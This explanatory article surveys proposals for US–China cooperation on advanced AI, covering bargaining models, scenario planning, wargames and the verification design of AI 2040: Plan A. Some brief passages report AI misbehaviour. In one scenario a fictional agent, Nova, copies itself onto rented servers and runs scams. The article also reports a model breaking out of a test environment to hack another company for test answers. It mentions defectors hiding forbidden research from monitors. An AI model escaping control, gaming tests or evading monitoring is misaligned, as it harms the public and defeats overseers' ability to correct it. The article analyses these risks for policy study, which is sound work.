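# Win-Win Scenarios for International Cooperation on Advanced AI

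## What is a win-win arrangement on advanced AI?

A win-win arrangement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between countries that leaves each of them better off, in its own judgment, than it would be with no agreement. Researchers and policy planners have proposed many, mostly between the United States and China. The typical design asks both governments not to build the most powerful AI systems as fast as they can. In return, each gets assurance that its rival is also holding back, and in some designs a share of what the technology earns, neither of which it could secure alone.

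*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an economic model of two rival AI firms, use "capability frontier" similarly, to mean the higher of the two firms' capability levels. *Superintelligence* is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, concede that the field has no agreed definition of it, which makes a treaty against it harder to write. Many authors write instead about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a lower bar, which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can.

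*Compute* is the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that, for at least a decade, developers have been able to turn more data and computing power into steadily better AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) expects that a project to build superintelligence would need data centers so large that a rival could easily see them being built. Negotiators would prefer to limit capability itself, but they can't count it the way they count missiles, so most designs limit compute in the hope that capability will continue to track it closely.

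An arrangement is win-win if it leaves each party better off than the *no-deal outcome*, which is what that party expects if negotiations fail. Because the comparison is not with the present day, an agreement could leave both countries growing more slowly than they do now and still be win-win, provided each expects a race to end worse. The gains need not be equal or fair. A country that receives a tenth of the benefit still wins in this sense if it expected less from no deal, though its government may refuse anyway because its rival gains more.

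If a win-win arrangement is one that leaves both sides better off than no arrangement, a party can turn a bad offer into a win-win one by making the alternative worse. A robber who demands your money or your life is proposing a win-win bargain in this sense. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) recommends strategic pressure between great powers to overcome barriers to mutual benefit, not to force concessions, but the government under pressure may not see the difference.

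In practice people use "win-win" for three different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Some win-win deals prevent a shared harm. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries benefited, though neither grew richer, because an accidental escalation would have been a disaster for both. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this case and adds that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. In AI, the harm planners usually have in mind is loss of control, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that they can no longer correct or switch off. Such a system would threaten its builder as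 much as its builder's rival. Both countries get the full benefit of preventing loss of control, so they don't have to agree on how to divide it.

In other deals, the parties share a gain. Bucknall and colleagues point to the International Space Station and to ITER, a fusion project in which rival powers split the enormous costs and which is nine years behind schedule. The closest equivalent in AI so far is commerce. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the American chipmaker Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China, with a 25 percent fee on every sale. China would get chips and the United States would get money. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) reports that critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused Trump of selling out national security. The parties have to split this kind of gain, and they can quarrel over the split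 even when both want the deal.

"Win-win" is also a diplomatic slogan. "Win-win cooperation" (*hezuo gongying*) has been a stock phrase of Chinese foreign policy for years. Xi Jinping put it in the title of a 2015 address to the United Nations General Assembly, and Chinese officials apply it to trade, loans and infrastructure as readily as to technology. The phrase describes a kind of relationship and includes no estimate of what either side would have without a deal, so a reader cannot test it like a claim about gains and losses. A Chinese statement in favor of win-win cooperation on AI may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that Beijing has compared a particular offer with its no-deal outcome and found the offer better. Recent American slogans have emphasized competition instead, such as Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

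### The surplus and how to divide it

*The Puzzle of War*, an essay on why states fight when they could bargain, uses a simple numerical example that also applies to AI if we replace the war with a race. Two countries compete for a prize worth 10. Both believe the stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning. Each expects to lose 2 whether or not it wins, which in an AI race would come from duplicated spending, hurried safety work and some risk of disaster.

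With no deal, the stronger country expects 6 − 2 = 4 and the weaker expects 4 − 2 = 2. Together they expect 6 from a prize worth 10. The other 4 is the *surplus*, the value a deal would save by avoiding a race. Any split that gives the stronger country more than 4 and the weaker more than 2 is win-win, so the stronger country's share can be anything between 4 and 8. As that share rises from 4 to 8, the stronger country's part of the surplus grows from almost none to almost all.

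Now let the stronger country grow more confident.

| Stronger country's estimate of its own chance | Weaker country's estimate of its own chance | Least the stronger will take | Least the weaker will take | Stronger country's possible share | Surplus both can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 40% | 6 | 2 | 6 to 8 | 2 |
| 100% | 40% | 8 | 2 | 8 only | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 6 | 0 | 6 to 10 | 4 |

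As the stronger country comes to expect victory, it demands more, and the range closes from below until nothing remains to bargain over. But in the bottom row, the weaker country agrees that it will probably lose and lowers its own demand, so the range moves without getting any narrower. The range disappears when the two governments disagree, so that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. Such disagreement can easily arise over AI because measurements of what the systems can do are so imprecise. Rendall and colleagues expect different governments to reach different conclusions about how the technology shifts the balance of power.

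By contrast, the more seriously both governments take the danger of advanced AI, the more room they have to bargain. If the odds stay at 60 to 40 but each country's expected cost rises from 2 to 3, because both have come to fear losing control of what they build, the least they will accept falls to 3 for the stronger country and 1 for the weaker. The stronger country's share can now lie anywhere between 3 and 9, and the surplus grows from 4 to 6. This is why much of the writing on AI agreements focuses on the chance of catastrophe.

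### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The surplus calculation holds only if both countries do what they agreed to do, and each country controls only its own conduct. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this problem. In both, analysts look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

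The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the *prisoner's dilemma* in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a version in which two countries decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them while its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

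| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore that both build (bottom right), although both countries would prefer that both hold back (top left).

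The *stag hunt* takes its name from a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman, who call this game a trust dilemma, think it is the right picture of a race to superintelligence. These are their illustrative payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
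| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, which gets it 10 instead of 2. If B races, A does best by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but doubt about each other keeps them from it.

A negotiator needs to know which table applies, because the two require different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even when it is certain that its rival is complying. With the numbers above, it gains 1 whatever it believes about the rival. An agreement therefore has to change the payoffs, through penalties or the threat of losing future cooperation. In the stag hunt, a government wants to comply if it is confident enough that the other side will, so an agreement depends mainly on *verification*, the means by which one party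 checks that another is keeping an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. With their payoffs, restraint is the better bet for any government that puts its rival's chance of complying above one in nine. But that threshold depends on the payoffs they chose. A government might fear being left behind at its rival's mercy much more than it fears a race. If the payoff for being left behind drops from 0 to −50 and the others stay the same, the threshold rises to about 86 percent. The game is still a stag hunt, but restraint is much riskier, so verification would have to be much better.

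Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the incentive to break out of it would be too great, which is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post quotes him and answers that whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the prize. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough to make the race a stag hunt; if it would be ninety-nine times as bad, a 1 percent chance is enough. Formal models mostly agree. Abraham and colleagues get both games from a single payoff table, depending on whether the shared risk exceeds the reward for moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial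 General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding catastrophic risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint are both equilibria when the danger is moderate.

Babic and Wong also settle on the stag hunt, but they define it unusually, by the kind of good at stake: one that many can use at once but that an owner can withhold. Game theorists define it by the ordering of the payoffs. Babic and Wong's description of the stag is still useful because it includes both commercial gains and the mistakes that both countries would avoid. These authors disagree less about the logic than about the odds and severity of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to measure. The game depends on what the two governments believe about both.

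### Why the United States and China

Most scenarios have two parties because the means of building superintelligence are mainly in two countries, the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model by the immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. Katzke and Futerman expect that only a state with command of AI companies, data centers and chip factories could try to build superintelligence. They consider the United States and its allies best placed to do so and name China as a possible competitor. Either country could also undermine the other's restraint by continuing development alone. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, similarly argues that neither country can fully address the dangers of AI without the other.

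It is less clear that the United States and China are running the same race. According to Werbach, the Biden administration treated AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win, while the Trump administration means to win it. Xi's talk of taking the lead in AI is closer to Biden's view. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, at least in public, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if American talk of a race takes hold. If they are right, the two governments would face very different outcomes without a deal. Washington, fearing defeat in a race to superintelligence, might make large concessions to call it off. Beijing would want something other than an end to the race in return for signing.

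A two-party model is also a simplification. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Better algorithms may eventually let smaller players do on ordinary hardware what now takes a giant data center. Werbach is unsure that the two-sided pattern will last.

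## How do planners build a cooperative scenario and test it?

A payoff table gives each country one choice, but a real agreement on advanced AI would involve hundreds over many years. A government might keep its word in the first year and have good reason to break it in the fourth. Planners write scenarios, which are detailed stories of how events could unfold, to find such moments before they happen.

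The planner first lists the drivers, which are the uncertain factors that would change the outcome, such as how fast AI improves or how far ahead one country is. Next, the planner describes the starting world, including what each country has and knows on the first day. The planner then decides how each actor will behave. The actors the scenario is meant to advise can act as wisely as the planner likes, but the others must follow their incentives, even if that means cheating. Finally, the planner writes the events year by year, checking at each step whether any party would now benefit from *defection*, which is breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. If one would, the planner changes something earlier and rewrites the events that follow.

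Planners differ most over which actors they assume will act wisely. When they write an exploratory set of futures, they assume this of no one. They give each future different drivers and test the same policy in all of them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, recommends this method for AI because neither expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions about it. The British government's science office, GO-Science, did something similar in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It combined six uncertainties into five futures and left out any intervention by the British government, so that officials could test their own policies against them.

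A *normative scenario* is a detailed story of how events should go, written to recommend a course of action. The planner starts from the desired outcome and works back to the decisions that would have to come first. Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) made the case for such scenarios outside AI in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s*, arguing that experts have little hope of calming relations between Washington and Beijing without a realistic vision of what calmer relations would look like.

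### One cooperative future among five

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a set of AI scenarios with an unusually full account of how it made them. Its researchers cut an initial list of 25 drivers to nine by dropping those that mattered mainly as causes or effects of others. For example, they dropped public backlash because it would matter mostly by making a treaty or a slowdown more likely. They then defined each of the nine as a statement that is either true or false.

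| Driver | True if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably plan and carry out ordinary mental tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to make an AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
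| Narrow American lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to outpace each other |
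| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict models above some threshold |

Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations. The researchers threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, looking at two or three drivers at a time. For instance, they assumed that governments would not start an arms race over AI that could not speed up AI research, which alone rules out 128 combinations. They grouped what remained into about ten storylines, which eventually became five scenarios with alternative endings.

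Filters like these involve more opinion than they seem to. The researchers also excluded any no-treaty world in which one developer leads all others by a year while the American lead over China is under a year. They reasoned that both could not be true while companies lead AI development, but both can be true if the leading developer is Chinese. The filter therefore removed a world in which the United States would have to negotiate while behind, which an American negotiator might want to consider.

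Twenty experts commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the scenarios. The researchers had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. After hearing that a long, tense standoff was also possible, they wrote both endings. They gave no likelihoods for the scenarios, because they wanted policymakers to think about each one instead of picking the most probable.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the five stories in full. In the cooperative one, "Diplomacy", an accident prompts countries to cooperate. In late 2027 Nova, an AI agent made by a fictional American company, copies itself onto rented servers and runs scams, collecting about $140,000 before the company and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. The damage is small, but the public is stunned, and within weeks AI safety tops diplomatic agendas. Washington hosts a summit in early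 2028, and the American and Chinese leaders get a hotline.

The deal comes a year later and is modest. In February 2029 the most cautious American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. It asks both governments to ban any more capable model, even for use only inside companies. The two leaders refuse because neither wants to risk falling behind and a treaty would not end their fear of secret projects. They agree instead to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, to tighten security at data centers, and to ban open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The agreement does not limit private development because, although each government can see what the other's companies release, neither can see everything the other is building in private.

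The scenario has two endings. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers find a way to detect deception inside AI systems and then a general method for controlling them. By late 2031 the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries have signed a treaty that licenses advanced AI and shares the revenue from a 25 percent tax on it. In "Unstable Pause", safety research lags and nobody finds a reliable way to verify a wider halt. In 2031 a new American president allows a one-year pilot of research agents inside classified facilities. China does the same within days, and the generals on both sides treat the pilots as a race.

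The diplomats act much the same way in both endings, and their success depends on whether the science works. In the contrasting "Arms Race" scenario, there is no Nova to frighten everyone, China steals American models, and a proposed pause fails because neither side can verify it. An official who wants a US–China deal can learn from these stories that a scare might make one possible, and that the two governments would then agree only to what they could verify. The stories are less helpful for reaching a deal before an accident happens.

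### Writing a policy out until it breaks

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research speeds up until people may lose control of AI. Its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation built around a regime in which the United States and China regulate AI together.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains how the group tests such proposals. Someone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, in roughly the game-theoretic sense.

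Asking what happens next is most useful for testing slogans. Many American strategies amount to beating China in a race to AGI. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a year's lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a license, or enjoy a year of economic growth until China caught up. A strategist can talk about winning without choosing among these until they have to write a scenario with dates. Calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" have the same problem if nobody has worked out who would build what.

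Planners use the equilibrium test to find defectors. The group warns that planners can easily forget that countries which sign a safety agreement would otherwise be racing, and are probably looking for ways out of it. In their own scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. While writing that scene, they saw that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash program to develop it at an earlier point in the story. They say this changed their view of what governments should do first.

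In "Diplomacy" the same technology is also not ready when the two leaders need it, so they limit the deal to what is possible without it. Özcan and colleagues left the obstacle in place because they were describing what might happen. The AI Futures Project was giving advice, and a government can act on advice to start work on verification early, so it removed the obstacle. The two groups did not identify this obstacle entirely independently, since Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations.

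The AI Futures Project admits that its method has drawbacks. A story follows a single path and does not show which parts its author is sure of. Writing in detail can make authors more confident while they remain confused about whatever they glossed over. People also tend to rate an event as more likely once they can picture it easily, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. But each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If each step is independent and 90 percent likely, a ten-step story has about a 35 percent chance of coming true, and a twenty-step story has about a 12 percent chance. The group therefore wants policies that would also work in many worlds other than the one described.

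One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails with a president like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls do not seem calculated to serve any national interest. The group had partly anticipated this, accepting that actors may behave against their interests but asking authors to explain why when they do. That seems a fair but limited answer. A planner who assumes that governments are calculating will usefully find where cheating pays, but will miss the leader who abandons a profitable deal over an insult.

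### Letting other people play the parts

An author who writes every role in a scenario can make the Chinese government a little more reasonable than it is. A *tabletop exercise* reduces this problem by having participants play the governments and companies in a simulation, so the author no longer controls what everyone does. The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises partly for this reason.

The best-documented series of games is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from an informal role-playing exercise. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had as many as 60. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university classes. In at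 least 39 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players form four teams, two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among the branches of a chart of future technologies. The chart ends in what the designers call radically transformative AI, which includes AGI. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, but under some conditions everybody loses. This combination of individual victory and shared loss can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

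In the preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) describe racing as the norm among players. International agreements came up repeatedly in play, but so did challenges to their robustness. The facilitators concluded that cooperation between countries was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game dramatically, as the Nova accident does in "Diplomacy".

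Gruetzemacher and colleagues put much of the competition into the game's rules. They explain that they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the project validates the growing alarm about runaway competition. The results also rest on the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-written the study. These facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose these limits, and anyone who quotes the results should too.

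The choice of players also matters. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members worry about AI far more than most people do. Such players might cooperate more readily than real officials would, so it is somewhat discouraging that racing was still the norm. On the other hand, players face no real losses and may take risks for fun. Officials in Beijing might worry most that none of the games took place in China. Of the games played, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and 8 online.

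RAND has since run exercises on a larger scale. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine crises within about a year, meant to build preparedness rather than predict events. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as a two-hour meeting of 10 to 16 people. In the four runs it covers, the players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council.

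*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario. Players learn that China has started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who stressed the dangers of AI itself leaned toward an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. This fits the idea that beliefs about catastrophe determine which game the two countries are in. But the exercise was about advice to an American president, so it could not show whether China would accept a deal.

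The robot insurgency exercise raises a difficulty for any plan that relies on a frightening accident. Its players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, which turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The leaders in "Diplomacy" are lucky that everyone soon knows what Nova did. If Washington had spent the first week blaming Beijing, the same accident might have ended the chance of a deal.

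Newer exercises have focused on other dangers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of an exercise with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. In August, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise could be useful, but it would be unlikely to produce a win-win arrangement.

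Two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise come closer to testing a cooperative scenario. In the first, the American government was competent, deeply worried about AI and determined to negotiate a pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent and worried government was China's. It had little to offer an American side that was ahead and did not share its fears, and the AIs won easily. The results suggest that it may matter which government is competent and worried, but two games are very little evidence, and the second began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China hardly any time.

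### Prediction and hope

Critics complain that normative scenarios blur what their authors expect with what they want. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post that announced Plan A, tries to avoid this by calling the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but says it is "plausible enough to aim for". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, is blunter in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calling the plan a wish list in which America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that serves their interests.

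A reader of the announcement replied that the political assumptions were still missing. As the reader described the scenario, American leaders have somehow come to share the AI safety community's view by 2028 that AI is a race to superintelligence they can manage only together with China. The reader also could not see why a government that believed this would leave the technology in private hands, when taking over unpopular AI companies might win votes.

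Plan A can be defended as advice, which can be good even if it is unlikely to be followed, but the predictions behind it still have to be correct. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking is not predicting that the patient will stop, but is predicting that stopping would help. In Plan A, the American offer is advice, while China's acceptance and continued compliance are predictions. "Plausible" is too low a standard for these predictions, because an American president who followed the advice would be risking a great deal on them. Alexander reports that the authors spent much of their effort justifying China's agreement, so they seem to know that they have to defend this prediction.

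The United States also won't have the same president throughout the scenario, which runs to 2040 and includes three presidential elections after 2028 if the final year counts. Advice to the president who signs the deal therefore includes a prediction about how later presidents will handle it. A plan that works only if the United States makes every decision well could be a poor guide for a government that makes a few bad ones.

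Alexander also offers Plan A as a minimum standard, so that anyone with a different policy should be able to show that it leads somewhere at least as good. This is a reasonable demand of politicians who don't know where their policies lead. But the comparison is fair only if every plan assumes equally wise governments. A modest treaty looks weak beside Plan A if only the treaty has to get through the actual Congress. One way to make the comparison fairer would be to test Plan A's deal outside its own scenario, in the futures that Özcan and colleagues wrote, starting with "Arms Race", where the two governments are already lying about their projects.

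## How would the US–China deal in AI 2040: Plan A work, and where could it break?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, about a year before American companies would have handed AI research over to AI entirely. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is meant to stop AI systems from improving AI systems at runaway speed, but most other things speed up, and by 2032 or 2033 the scenario's economy is growing at about 85 percent a year. Axios' *First look* (2026) was therefore a little misleading when it reported the scenario's release in July as a call to slow everything down.

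Kokotajlo summarizes the design in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments ban runaway self-improvement to buy time. They make companies publish how they train their most capable models, and they let other companies and countries catch up. They also make the chip build-up reversible, so that if the deal collapses, each country falls back to roughly the computing power it had at the start. Much of the serious criticism is about whether this last provision would work, and without it a broken deal could be worse than no deal.

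### Why each government signs

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that Chinese leaders in the story share some of Washington's fears about AI and believe they are losing the race, so they would prefer a tie that both sides enforce to a defeat. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the real Chinese leadership probably doesn't take loss of control very seriously and probably thinks time is on its side, and that it won't want a deal while it holds both views. He suggests that more incidents could change its mind, like the one in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test.

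The United States would give up more, because once American companies publish their methods, Chinese companies can copy them. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession, though he suspects that Chinese spies already get most of the methods anyway. In return, the United States locks in an advantage in compute, though it shrinks over time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the plan's figures. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 8 percent. By 2040, the United States has 35 percent, China has 20 percent and other countries have the rest, which reduces the American lead over China from ten to one to less than two to one.

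Kokotajlo gives three reasons for Washington to accept the deal. The first is that humans could lose control of AI. The second is that whoever commands a superintelligence could become dictator of the United States, so an official who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy should worry about American AI too. The third is that other nuclear powers might start a war if they saw they were about to become helpless. He thinks any one of these reasons could be enough. But the deal needs a president's signature, and he concedes that presidents and company heads are the hardest people to persuade, since one of them might hope to end up in command.

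Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make Washington reject the agreement. Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Kokotajlo replies that negotiators can add and subtract concessions until both sides are satisfied, and that he has no strong opinion about where they should end up. Anyone who calls the deal win-win is claiming that a package acceptable to both sides exists. One may, but *AI 2040: Plan A* covers how to enforce a bargain in far more detail than what its terms would be.

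An online critic, writing in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China will believe it is losing. The United States may lead by eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other areas. The critic finds it hard to imagine that a rising power would come to believe, within a few years, that only one of the most invasive deals in history can save it. In reply, the AI Futures Project conceded that the case for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal, as the side falling behind always does.

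The deal needs both countries to sign at the same time. News that frightens the side falling behind tends to reassure the side ahead, so a change in the race mostly changes which country is reluctant to sign. Fear of losing control of AI, however, can grow in both countries at once. Plan A therefore depends on that fear more than its other arguments suggest.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post also pointed out that the scenario distinguishes the American president, Congress and the heads of AI companies, but mostly treats China as a single actor. A treaty that made ordinary Chinese people rich might still weaken the party leaders who would have to approve it. Someone replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if the United States got superintelligence first. That is a good reason for them to want some deal, but they might still hold out for one that protected their own position.

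### Finding the chips

Alexander calls the arrangement "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. It starts with advanced AI chips, which only a few companies (such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China) design and only a few factories make. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check.

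Existing chips are harder to locate than new ones. Most of them sit in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers such sites easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Inspectors would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of the companies that made them. *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of all existing chips this way.

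Inspectors could use satellite images to check what governments declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with what their owners had announced. The images did not always match the announcements, so an inspector who relied on company statements and building permits would sometimes be wrong. Satellites can reveal an undeclared building, but they are much less useful for finding a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse.

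Smuggling makes it harder to count China's chips. American export controls have created a black market in chips, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's government may not know where all of them went. Even if both governments sincerely want a deal, Washington will suspect a secret project if China says it can't account for some of its chips, and Beijing will have no way to prove otherwise. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. China's ability to find its own chips matters more than the United States' ability to find them, because China can't show anyone chips it can't locate.

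### Inside the data centers

The two governments move the chips they have found into licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each side's auditors can inspect the other side's centers. Some only run finished models for customers, and what customers type is not made public. Others train new models, and their operators publish a running log of everything they do.

Inspections could start without new technology. Kokotajlo points out that China and the United States could send people to each other's data centers to confirm by touch that the chips are cold and off. This would be reliable but hugely expensive, because chips that are off earn nothing. If the chips stay on, inspectors need devices that can detect whether a data center is serving customers or secretly training AI. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, that a crash program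 would take 6 to 18 months, and that monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install the equipment.

Other researchers broadly agree that this is possible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, sketches a system that engineers could add to existing hardware and that would keep confidential data inside the building. But these are designs, and participants at a workshop that Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* were still deciding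 how to build small demonstrations and which components to use.

Publishing the logs goes further than inspection. Kokotajlo argued for it within the group, while his co-authors thought ordinary auditing might be enough. He replies that a company audited once a month has a month to misbehave between visits, and that its experts could persuade an official that dangerous training was harmless safety research. If the logs are public, rival companies can read them too, and they have a strong incentive to raise the alarm. Companies would keep the trained models secret so that terrorists could not download one and remove its safeguards.

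Openness gives any secret project access to the latest methods, and it gives companies less reason to invest in discoveries that competitors will see the same day. The AI Futures Project welcomes the second effect because it wants fewer new algorithms. According to a footnote in the plan, a defector might also hide forbidden research in the published logs by coding it to look innocent. A reader who noticed the footnote complained that nobody had estimated how much could be hidden this way. Kokotajlo himself thinks publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

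According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the monitoring would also let governments see what people do with AI, because they could read the traffic in these data centers as plain text. The plan reserves the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide for services guaranteed to keep no record of what users type. It allows a million times as much, the equivalent of 100 billion chips, for services without that guarantee. It also bans new advanced models that people could run on their own machines. In the scenario, nearly every business, campaign and laboratory runs on AI by the 2030s, so the critique compares the plan to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

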